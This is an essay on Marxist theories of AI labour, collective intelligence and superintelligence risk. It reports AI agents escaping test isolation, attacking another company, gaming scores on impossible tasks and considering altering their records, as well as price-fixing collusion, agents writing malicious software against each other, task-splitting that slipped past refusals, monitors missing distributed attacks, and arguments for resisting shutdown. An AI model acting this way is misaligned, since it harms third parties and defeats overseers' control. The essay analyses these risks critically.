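*Inhuman Power*, by Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019), is the fullest Marxist treatment of machines that could do any job. They criticise both writers on the left who play down AI by stressing the people still working behind it and those who expect automation to free everybody from work. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, places Gray and Suri's research on hidden online workers in the first group.

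The chapter "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labor" considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn to work in many fields, as people can. It builds on earlier work by Kjøsen, who in 2013 applied Marx's theory of value to a future with androids, as Kjøsen and Steinhoff recall. Marx defined labour power as the mental and physical abilities that a human being uses to produce something useful. The chapter examines whether the human being is essential to that definition. If what matters is a general ability to learn and do different kinds of work, an AGI could have labour power. According to the summary *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, *Inhuman Power* suggests that an AGI could then be variable capital and produce surplus value.

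The book draws on research on animals to weaken Marx's sharp distinction between people and everything else. It also uses DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as evidence that creativity isn't limited to people. Khreiche quotes the book's conclusion that AGI might make humanity "outdated hardware" for running capitalism. In *Dyer-Witheford: AI Capitalism* (2019), an interview with the site DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford warns people who hope AI will free them from capital that capital may instead become free from people. At the time he still regarded general AI as largely science fiction.

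General ability alone would not make an AI a worker in Marx's sense, because workers also have to sell their labour power. Imagine two identical copies of an AI agent that do the same job equally well for one company. The company owns the first and runs it on its own computers. The second is legally a person, rents computing power, hires itself out to the company, and has to keep finding work to pay its bills. On Ross's account, the first is constant capital and creates no value. The second looks much more like a wage worker, and *Inhuman Power* gives a Marxist reason to treat it as one.

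The copies are identical, so the difference in value comes from who owns them and how they make their living, not from their abilities. Saying that a machine creates no value therefore implies no limit on what it can do. On Ross's account, Einstein's theory also created no value, because nobody was paying him to work it out, but it still changed physics.

We also can't infer from the claim whether people could control such a machine. A computer worm that spreads through a hospital's network creates no value, but that doesn't help the hospital stop it. In Marx's own account of the factory, machinery creates no value but sets the pace for the workers, who create all the value and have hardly any control.

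## Intelligence as a social division of labour: one mind or many agents

Of the five arguments for the exclusion claim, the remaining one starts from the thesis that intelligence is a property of organised cooperation rather than of any individual mind. If so, a superintelligent mind might be a contradiction in terms.

Other people supplied the problem, many of the methods, an objection and some of the help for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the idea that saved the proof came to Wiles himself. The theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 350 years, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic, Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and two months later a reviewer asked a question that exposed a gap. Wiles worked on the gap for a year, first alone and then with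 a former student, Richard Taylor, before realising that an approach he had discarded would close it.

### A weak and a strong version

The weak form of the social theory of intelligence is that minds develop and work through society, which is true of Wiles and of anyone else who has learned to talk. The strong form is that nothing outside a human society can be intelligent, and only this form would exclude a superintelligent machine.

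Octopuses are a problem for the strong form. They live mostly alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young have nobody to teach them. They can still learn to open jars. A defender could reply that full intelligence requires language and shared standards for a good answer. But language models use language, and people hold them to those standards. To exclude them, the defender would have to add that only living members of a human society count, which makes the theory true by definition and puts no limit on what a machine can do.

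Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) take a position between the two. They describe human intelligence as "social, embodied and collective", and conclude that the claim that AI is about to surpass it is much less convincing than it sounds. This is a fair warning about comparisons, since a model that outperforms every chemist individually has not yet outperformed the field as a whole. But it only raises the standard AI would have to meet. A system could also be superintelligent without meeting that standard, because the definition compares it with the best person, not with everybody together.

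### Thinking outside the head

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins gave the social theory its best-known case study in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). He watched a navigation team bring a US Navy ship into harbour. Two sailors sighted landmarks from either side of the ship and telephoned the bearings to a third, who wrote them down. A fourth drew the bearings as lines on a chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. Hutchins called this distributed cognition, because the system that worked out the position included several people, their instruments and the chart.

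When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the crew had to do extra arithmetic for every bearing. After a few dozen attempts, they had settled into an efficient way of dividing the work. This arrangement emerged as each sailor adjusted to what the others were passing on, without anyone designing it.

Hutchins also pointed out that Turing modelled his machine on a person manipulating symbols with pencil and paper. He argued that AI researchers then mistook the whole system of person, pencil and paper for what happens inside the person's head. In his view, the computer copies a social and cultural system but leaves out the person. This is close to the labour theory of automation, though he reached it without relying on Marx. But it doesn't support the exclusion claim, because if sailors, telephones and charts can think together, it isn't obvious why a system without people could not.

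Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, is more hostile to AI. He argues that the field took its idea of intelligence from the autonomous individual of Locke and Kant, and that this mistake carried over into neural networks. A language model is a statistical model of what people have written on the Web, so its intelligence comes from people and machines together. Halpin would rather develop the collective intelligence imagined by the internet pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, in which computers connect people instead of replacing them. He doesn't show, however, that trying to build autonomous AI would fail.

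The most careful version of this argument, which also does not draw on Marx, is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Farrell, Gopnik and two other social and computer scientists. The paper compares language models with writing, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses a great deal of detail about who wants what into one number that people can use, and a language model similarly compresses what people have written. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

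Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are agents. They write that an agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, and can form new goals. They think more data and computing power would not give models these abilities. But they see "no reason, in principle" why an artificial system could not have them one day, since human brains do. Proponents of a leading social theory of AI therefore reject the exclusion claim.

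Their account of what models lack has held up less well. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes its plan acts on its surroundings and revises its beliefs, though it usually still gets its goal from someone else. A follow-up paper, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a "category error" to expect that large models will turn into agents with motives of their own. That may be true of the model itself, which is a file of numbers, but a system that uses the model can be an agent, just as people who use a language are agents even though the language isn't.

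### The argument from a single mind

The argument for exclusion has three steps:

1. Intelligence is social.
2. A superintelligence would be a single mind.
3. Therefore no superintelligence can exist.

The first step has to mean the strong version, since the weak one allows a single mind that learned from society. The second step misdescribes what people who worry about superintelligence believe. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms it could take. One thinks like a person but far faster, and another thinks better. The third, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general fields vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. He expected it to do best on problems that split easily into parts. Even if the argument worked, it would not rule out this third form.

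Pasquinelli's view that AI is superhuman "as a collective actor" but not a superintelligence has the same gap, because it assumes that a superintelligence must be a single mind. Bostrom's book, which Pasquinelli cites in a footnote, describes a collective form. Pasquinelli calls AI's intelligence "sociomorphic", meaning that it takes its shape from society rather than the brain, but a superintelligence could be sociomorphic too.

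Some writers see the social nature of intelligence as a route to superintelligence. In *The Dance of Super-Human Intelligences*, Brockwell and Pescetelli (2025) argue that people working together are already a superhuman intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) accept that intelligence is social and conclude that an intelligence explosion will be social too. A year earlier, James Evans was one of the four who denied that large models are agents. The three now call the idea of one titanic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and law. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and eventually trillions of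 AI agents, which can copy themselves, give the copies subtasks and recombine the results.

Machine intelligence may well develop as many agents working together, but the historical argument for this has a weakness. People had to work together because nobody can enlarge a brain or merge two people's memories. Engineers can give one system more memory, so the reason for working in groups may be weaker for machines.

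*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the facts needed to identify the right one were divided among them. Groups of the best model chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. Like human committees, the groups made the mistake of discussing what everyone already knew. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the facts among agents made decisions on this task worse.

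### Several voices in one model

One model might also contain a society. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate thoughts before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected the chains that two reasoning models and several ordinary chat models produced for 8,262 problems. They used another language model to look for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, or conflicting views that are later reconciled. The reasoning models showed far more of these signs than the chat models, even when the chains were equally long. On one chemistry problem, the judging model found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking the others' assumptions.

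To test whether conversation helps, Kim and colleagues used a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that responds to words like "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening it raised the model's success rate from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 23.8 per cent. In a separate experiment, models became more conversational under reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers.

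These results are better evidence that surprise helps a model than that a society of voices does. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its work and backtrack more often, which people can do without imagining other people. The count of voices is also rough. On real debates, the judging model matched words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. And the voices in a model share all their parameters and read the same text, so none has information that the others lack.

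The exclusion argument fails whether or not Kim and colleagues are right. If they are, a single machine can provide the society that intelligence needs, and if they aren't, the model reasons well without that society.

### A division of labour among machines

Who divides the work among many cooperating agents also matters for the labour theory. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used about 10,000 agents, but two other mathematical projects show more clearly what people contributed. Both involved formalisation, which means rewriting a known proof so that a computer can check every step, and both used Lean, a programming language made for this.

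| Project (2026) | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | A platform for coordination and occasional instructions |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | A blueprint and direction by staff |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | 60 statements, definitions, 47 proved lemmas, a hierarchy and a database |

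Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, they succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that four researchers had built. Prove2Me records which statements depend on which. Any agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to prove. One of the platform's designers, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to do first, for instance to get a particular theorem "done soon". The agents therefore divided much of the work themselves, but within a system that people had designed.

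Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a second run without Prove2Me or any instructions from a researcher along the way. They named one agent as lead and the other 999 as helpers, and gave them all a shared database, which they used to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left and encouraged it to keep going. People had already divided the proof into 60 statements, but with nearly 17 agents per statement, the agents must have worked out most of the finer division themselves.

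People had a larger part in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a set of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, names 31 human contributors and shows the plan they gave the agents, with 108 milestones drawn from 139 books and papers.

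The work exposed 34 significant problems in the published record. The worst was a gap in the argument for an important theorem. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, Axiom's AI system found the gap and closed it by proving a new theorem, working with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the original proof.

The classification fits the labour theory quite well, since the agents followed a proof that a hundred people had divided among themselves. But the milestones reflect how the results depend on each other, not how people divided the work. Apart from the new theorem, the agents in both projects were rewriting proofs that people had already found. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result but a great deal about formalisation (The Next Web, *The man paid to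 prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

In another test, with even less guidance, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, to find security flaws in 15 software projects, and a forum where they could talk. The agents started out identical, but they built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Adam Smith similarly thought that a philosopher and a street porter differ more because of their occupations than by nature. The agents found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21. But the agents with the forum also used about four times as much computation and could search in more places. Where both groups searched the same code, they did about equally well for the computation they used.

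The same method failed when the agents had to build a computer game. Anthropic let some teams organise themselves, gave others fixed roles and put others under a chief executive, but all the games were bad. The parts of a game depend on one another much more than security flaws do, and no proof checker can test whether a game is fun.

A division of labour can therefore arise among machines, at least where the work splits easily and someone or something can check the pieces. If developers train a later model on records of how such teams worked, the model will imitate a division of labour that people had not worked out, which is a new possibility for the labour theory.

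### When a team is one agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a test for whether a group is itself an agent. They define an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and acts to make the world match those goals. A group can meet these conditions if it is organised well enough. A market can't, because only its individual traders have goals.

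Staying consistent is the hard part for a group. Suppose three agents vote on whether a proof is finished, which requires that its steps are valid and that it proves the right theorem.

| | Are the steps valid? | Is it the right theorem? | Is the proof finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

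Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both requirements and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no rule, including majority voting, can always avoid such contradictions if it treats all members alike and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

The team could instead vote on the two requirements and use the results to answer the third question. It would then declare the proof finished even though two of its three members disagree. If there were three requirements and each member doubted a different one, the team would accept a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent consists only of its members and their organisation, but can hold views of its own.

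By this test, the 1,000 agents in Anthropic's second run were probably a single agent for a little over a day. The database and shared files represented what they had proved so far, the list of 60 statements gave them a goal, and the lead assigned work to close the gap between the two. Lean made it easy to stay consistent because it rejects invalid proofs. Agents that only trade with one another wouldn't pass the test. The number of minds therefore doesn't determine whether there is one agent or many, and a superintelligent team could be a single agent in every sense that matters to Bostrom.

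### Whether many agents are easier to control

Evans and colleagues think that a society of agents needs a different kind of control. Developers now correct a model much as a parent corrects a child, which won't work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", with roles and rules like those of a courtroom, which functions no matter who the judge is. Some AI systems would check others, and people would stay involved. But they also observe that a company or a state acts with an agency "that no individual member can fully control". If so, moving from one mind to many only shifts the worry about control from the mind to the organisation.

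Checks and balances also work only if the parties are reasonably independent, and copies of one model are not. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of the code the same name. When Anthropic had agents compete as shopkeepers, each aiming to maximise its own profit, they started fixing prices almost at once. They kept matching prices to the penny after Anthropic removed every direct way for them to communicate.

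Agents with incompatible goals caused a different problem. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, but didn't tell them about one another. The agents soon mistook one another for saboteurs, locked each other out and wrote malicious software to protect their work. Newer models did better, and with Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the conflicts ended in a truce. This is encouraging, although agents that are good at making peace with one another may also be good at working together against someone else.

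Dividing work can also hide its purpose from those who do it. De Prony's clerks didn't need to know what a logarithm was. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group used this in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to other copies of Claude, which might have refused the whole job. The paper also cites a proof that a group of agents may not accept correction even if each agent in it does. Safety tests on one agent at a time would miss both problems.

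One advantage of a team over a single mind is that its members have to communicate, and people can read what they write. In the second Fermat run, one program checked every command before it ran, another reviewed the team's actions afterwards, and a single gateway handled all the agents' requests to the shared database. But Anderson points to research in which monitors that followed each agent separately failed to catch an attack divided among several. A monitor therefore has to examine the agents' work together to see what the team is doing.

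## Alienated labour as an autonomous power

People can lose control of something they made even if it has no mind. Marx thought this had already happened under capitalism, and the redescription claim draws on his account of how it happened.

### From alienation to the automatic subject

Marx wrote in *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844* that what workers produce confronts them as "a power independent of the producer". Suppose weavers make cloth for a mill owner, who sells it and spends part of the money on looms that need fewer weavers. The weavers' work has paid for the machines that make them easier to replace. In the section *Estranged Labour*, he concludes that the more workers produce, the less they can own and the more they fall "under the sway" of their product, capital.

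In *Capital*, Marx extended this idea to everyone who depends on a market, including the owners. He called it commodity fetishism, after religions in which people worship an object they have carved. Suppose a town's potters all make too many pots and the price halves. To each potter this looks like a fact about pots, although it results entirely from what other people did. The potters would be wrong to think that a pot has a price by nature, as it has a weight, but the fall in price really does ruin them. Marx wrote that the relations between producers appear to them "as what they really are", so fetishism isn't simply an illusion.

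Marx took two descriptions of the factory from Andrew Ure, who had boasted that machines could defeat strikes. In one, many kinds of worker tend a system of machines. In the other, the factory is a "vast automaton" with mechanical and intellectual organs, all subordinate to a self-regulating force. Marx pointed out that the first makes the collective worker the subject and the machinery its object, while the second makes the machinery the subject and the workers its organs. He thought the first could fit any large-scale use of machines, but that the second was typical of their use by capital, which implies that the same machinery could serve the workers.

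Marx's most abstract version of this idea concerns money. A bakery owner who spends 100 on flour, ovens and wages and sells the bread for 120 can spend the 120 on the next round. At the same rate of profit, the sum grows to 144 after the second round and about 619 after the tenth. The money keeps turning into other things and back, and only the growing sum lasts. Marx called value in this process an "automatic subject".

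The bakery owner still makes every decision, but if they spend the profit on holidays while rivals buy better ovens, the rivals will sell cheaper bread and the bakery will probably close. Competition removes the owners who don't pursue growth, much as natural selection produces good eyes without aiming at sight. Capital as a whole can therefore behave as if it had a goal, although it isn't an agent that selects actions.

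### Illusion or domination

Marxists have used this account in two ways, which have different implications for AI.

Schaffer and Pasquinelli mostly argue that a machine's autonomy is an illusion that hides workers, as Schaffer said of Babbage's engine. In a 2001 essay that Pasquinelli quotes, Schaffer also connects judgements about intelligent machines with "the status of those who rely on intelligence for their social legitimacy". These people have an interest in what counts as intelligence. Pasquinelli applies Ure's phrase "vast automaton" to delivery and taxi platforms, which are made up of users, carers, drivers and riders. Customers see an app that seems to run itself and can easily forget the riders who deliver the food.

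The historian Moishe Postone, in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), argued that the domination is real even though people made it. Suppose the average weaver makes 10 metres of cloth an hour, and one weaver gets a loom that makes 20. For a while, this weaver's hour is worth twice as much as anybody else's. Once most weavers have the new loom, an hour's labour is worth 20 metres, and anyone who still makes 10 gets half an hour's value for an hour's work. Everybody has had to speed up, yet an hour of average work creates no more value than before. Nobody ordered this, even secretly, and the pressure on each weaver comes from other weavers in the same position.

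Steinhoff (2019), in *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, looked for this kind of domination in the AI industry. Some Marxists in Virno's tradition thought that people who work with knowledge and communication were becoming independent of capital. If they were right, AI developers should be the best example. Steinhoff interviewed workers and managers and found that employers still controlled the work. He concluded that the industry shows "an increasing autonomy of capital", and that these theorists had mistaken obsolescence for autonomy. A firm may leave its engineers alone more because it needs them less, which is not the kind of independence the theorists hoped for.

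The two uses don't contradict each other. A delivery rider may be invisible to customers and also unable to change what the app demands.

### Four senses of autonomy

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for four properties:

- Autonomy from human input means that a system keeps going without people's continuing work.
- Autonomy from human control means that people cannot stop or redirect it when they want to.
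- Autonomy from capital's purposes means that it does things that don't serve its owners' profit.
- Setting its own goals means that it adopts aims nobody gave it.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A forest fire needs no human work and may be impossible to stop, but it has no goals.

A market depends on human input because it consists of people trading, or of software that trades for them. No single trader controls it. Governments have more power over it, but often find it easier to close a market than to get the result they want from it. A capitalist market regularly ruins individual capitalists, but it pushes the survivors towards profit, so it has little autonomy from capital's purposes. It fails List and Pettit's test for a group agent because it has no goals of its own.

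A corporation usually passes that test, and it can change its goals. Nokia, for example, went from making paper and rubber boots to making telephones. But a corporation still needs staff, and most don't last if they stop making money. It is harder to say who controls a corporation.

A good example in O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* is OpenAI, whose non-profit board was supposed to put humanity's benefit ahead of profit. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because of concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that capital overrode the people whose job was to restrain the company. But the staff and Microsoft's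 managers who overrode them were also people, so OpenAI escaped its board's control while remaining under human control.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test OpenAI was running in July 2026 to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, and METR gives examples of agents that recognised the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

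Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. They also looked into altering the records of what they had done.

The agents had a division of labour. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. It reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything". Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. A quotation in the comments on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

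Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. They had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The exact proportions may therefore be wrong, but the attack is not in doubt. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accepts that the company's safeguards failed and says an internal research prototype was mainly responsible.

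The agents had some autonomy from human input. They worked for days without guidance, but they depended on OpenAI's staff and suppliers to keep their computers running.

The agents also escaped human control for a time. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The company had the power to switch the agents off, but that power was useless until someone knew there was a reason to use it.

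It is less clear whether the agents acted independently of capital's purposes. The attack did nothing for OpenAI's profits and harmed another company. But the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and developers reward models for high scores. They were rather like salespeople who act against their firm's interests by falsifying their figures to meet its target.

OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing, and they chose the means. This doesn't fully explain why some of them took risks for the others. In one message that Sanders's office quotes, an agent wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If an agent cared only about its own score and that score was already lost, it risked nothing by helping the group, but it had nothing to gain either. Perhaps the agent hoped the group would find a trick that could rescue it too. Or it may have adopted the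 group's success as a goal, one that nobody at OpenAI had given it.

The view that machine autonomy is an illusion explains part of this incident. People wrote the impossible tasks, failed to isolate the agents and chose to run a model that OpenAI called "highly-persistent". A headline about rogue AI leaves these people out. But no hidden workers were operating the agents. Postone's view fits better, since people had made something that then acted against their wishes.

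### What redescription changes

In its strongest form, the redescription claim is that a superintelligent agent would come from human labour and could make Marx's "automatic subject" literally true. So far, capital has depended on owners, who sometimes retire or give their money away, and on workers, who sometimes strike. An agent that could do any job and whose goal was to increase a sum of money would need neither. It would consist of what millions of people had written, discovered and worked out together, and they would face it as a power with its own purpose. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues imagined something similar in *Inhuman Power*.

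Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy while working exactly as its makers intend, because it only needs to amplify the existing concentration of capital. He thinks this could happen even if AI made most people materially better off for a while.

If the redescription claim is right and the AI is alienated labour, responsibility lies with those who decided to build and run it, and with the investors who paid for it. In the July incident, this means OpenAI. The people whose work went into the model can also claim a say in what happens to it. Describing the AI as an alien mind can instead make it look like the culprit, or like a natural disaster that nobody could have prevented.

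It also changes what counts as the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" lie behind the worst incidents and how training and deployment produced them. A Marxist would also ask why the company trained and deployed its models that way. For example, customers will pay for an agent that doesn't give up on a long job, so a company has a commercial reason to make its agents persistent. This plausibly explains part of what happened in July, though METR's investigation did not cover the company's business decisions.

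If private ownership and competition are the cause, the remedies include public or common ownership, workers' organisation and public control over what companies may build. Better training methods might still help, but on this view they would not remove the cause.

Lachlan Ross (2021), in *Transhumanism As the Evolution of the Real Subsumption of Labour Under Capital*, points out that, for Marx, steam power was already advanced enough to reduce people to a means of creating value. He concludes that sophisticated technology is not in itself the problem. This makes the theory very general, but harder to use for explaining what would be new about a superintelligence, which, unlike a steam engine, could notice that people were about to turn it off.

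The economist Glen Weyl says in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as collective systems. Some socialists say that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, replies that this is "not exactly reassuring". If people have failed to control a system as slow as capitalism, they have less reason to expect success with a faster one.

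### A wrong goal under any owner

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a serious objection to the Marxist remedies. A system that has learned the wrong goal could be dangerous no matter who owns it.

Suppose a lab trains a model on a task that is accidentally impossible. Of 1,000 attempts, 998 fail and two pass by cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the cheating, because only those two attempts were rewarded. The update is the same whether the lab belongs to shareholders, a ministry or a cooperative.

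A goal can also be harmful without looking harmful. One standard argument, instrumental convergence, holds that almost any final goal gives a system reason to seek power and resources. O'Sullivan summarises this argument, though he is sceptical of the tradition behind it. A publicly owned medical system can't cure anybody once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown unless its training has given it a stronger reason to allow it.

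Some socialist writing supports the objection. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* discusses Aaron Benanav's argument that both capitalism and state socialism organised the economy around a single criterion, which was profit under capitalism and gross output under state socialism. If planners set a nail factory's target in tonnes, the managers have reason to make heavy nails, whether or not anybody needs them. This fault can arise without capitalists, and it is much the same as that of an AI model that learns to get a high score without doing the task.

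The Marxist reply is that competition determines which goals companies train into their models and how quickly. Suppose each of two labs can either test a model for three more months or release it now. If both test, each earns 5. If only one tests, it earns 1 and its rival earns 8. If both release, each earns 3. Each lab therefore earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both tested than if both released. Managers face this incentive even if they understand the danger.

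The companies' promises give this reply some support. According to Sanders's office, Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar commitments in 2025. The office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That judgement is political, but a promise to pause is hard to keep while competitors carry on.

Competition also affects which faults companies correct. If an agent deletes customers' files, the customers will complain, and the company that fixes the problem first will win business. But customers may never find out that an agent behaves well only while somebody is watching. The market therefore rewards companies for correcting the kinds of misalignment that customers notice and does little to correct the others, which may be more dangerous.

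But competition also has sources outside capitalism. The American and Soviet governments raced to build nuclear weapons without expecting to sell them, and state laboratories in rival countries could race to build AI. *The Gamble*, by the left-wing group Plan C, warns against the opposite mistake of treating AI as only a contest between great powers, because market competition, state investment and scientific discovery all drive its development. If the danger lies in the race, though, abolishing private ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient to remove it, since capitalist states could agree to slow down and socialist states could fail to reach such an agreement.

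The Marxist reply is therefore right about speed, but it doesn't answer the technical objection. A lab under no pressure to hurry would still have to work out how to give a system the right goal and how to tell whether it had succeeded.

### Superintelligence as ideology

Many on the left think this debate is a distraction. O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities in Cork, makes the case most fully. He argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate accountability and workers' rights into abstract puzzles about controlling a future mind. He says it also helps AI companies, because a firm that claims to be building humanity's last invention can justify an enormous valuation and present itself as the only responsible guardian. He adds that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it.

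The harms O'Sullivan wants people to notice are already happening. Amazon's warehouse workers walk where handheld devices direct them, and the system can dismiss those who fall behind. Content moderators, mostly in the Global South, look at images of violence and child abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. Scientific American has published a similar list of harms, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and wage theft by management software.

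Exaggerating what AI can do can also harm workers. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that employers use the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and more intense work. Some companies that claimed to have replaced people with AI later quietly rehired them or hired gig workers, so the threat can be effective even when the software can't do the job.

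Other critics are blunter. In *I Am Afraid of AI*, the Marxist literary scholar Darko Suvin (2024) calls the idea of a superior machine intelligence that saves or damns us "silly", though he fears that AI will help to kill or injure millions of people, mainly through war. According to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, the British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" after the disclosures of summer 2026. Phillips also discusses the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who regard the fear of extinction as part of the industry's sales pitch. Criticism that flatters a technology by exaggerating its power is usually called "criti-hype".

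These writers are right that a company can profit from fear of its own product, but an idea that is useful to the powerful can still be true. Insurance companies, for example, profit from the fear of fire, which is a real danger.

O'Sullivan's evidence is also weaker than his description of the motives. He says the loudest prophets are the people building the systems. Phillips answers that many of those calling for precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers, and mentions the Bank of England governor's warnings about risks to the banking system. O'Sullivan also uses a 2023 US executive order to show that regulation concentrates on future dangers, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, months before the essay appeared. In the OpenAI boardroom episode, a board meant to restrain an AI company failed to do so. That may show that the company's talk of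 saving humanity was hollow, but it should also worry anyone who thinks such a company may one day need to be stopped.

In the July incident, about seven months after O'Sullivan's essay, agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical, though these agents were not a superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

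Concern about the future need not displace concern about the present, and whether it does is partly a question of fact. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, by Hagen Blix, offers a better starting point for the left. Blix argues that if all the hype vanished, hardly any of AI's problems would disappear, because the problem is the political projects that AI serves. A critic who accepts this doesn't have to prove that AI is weak.

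### The left that takes the risk seriously

Phillips thinks the left should treat the danger as real and respond with both workers' power and state regulation. He compares the sceptics' argument to reading the story of the boy who cried wolf as proof that there are no wolves. He also argues that advanced AI could do enormous damage even if it never killed everyone. This is only a partial answer to the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, who had asked how AI could possibly kill everybody, because it leaves the question of extinction open.

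Other left-wing groups accept the risk but respond to it differently. The World Socialist Web Site's *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026) considers the concern legitimate but says that the campaign around it serves profit and American war plans. The Australian communist party CPA (M-L) accepts that superintelligence could end humanity and concludes that the only solution is socialist revolution. If the danger is close, a revolution may come too late to prevent it.

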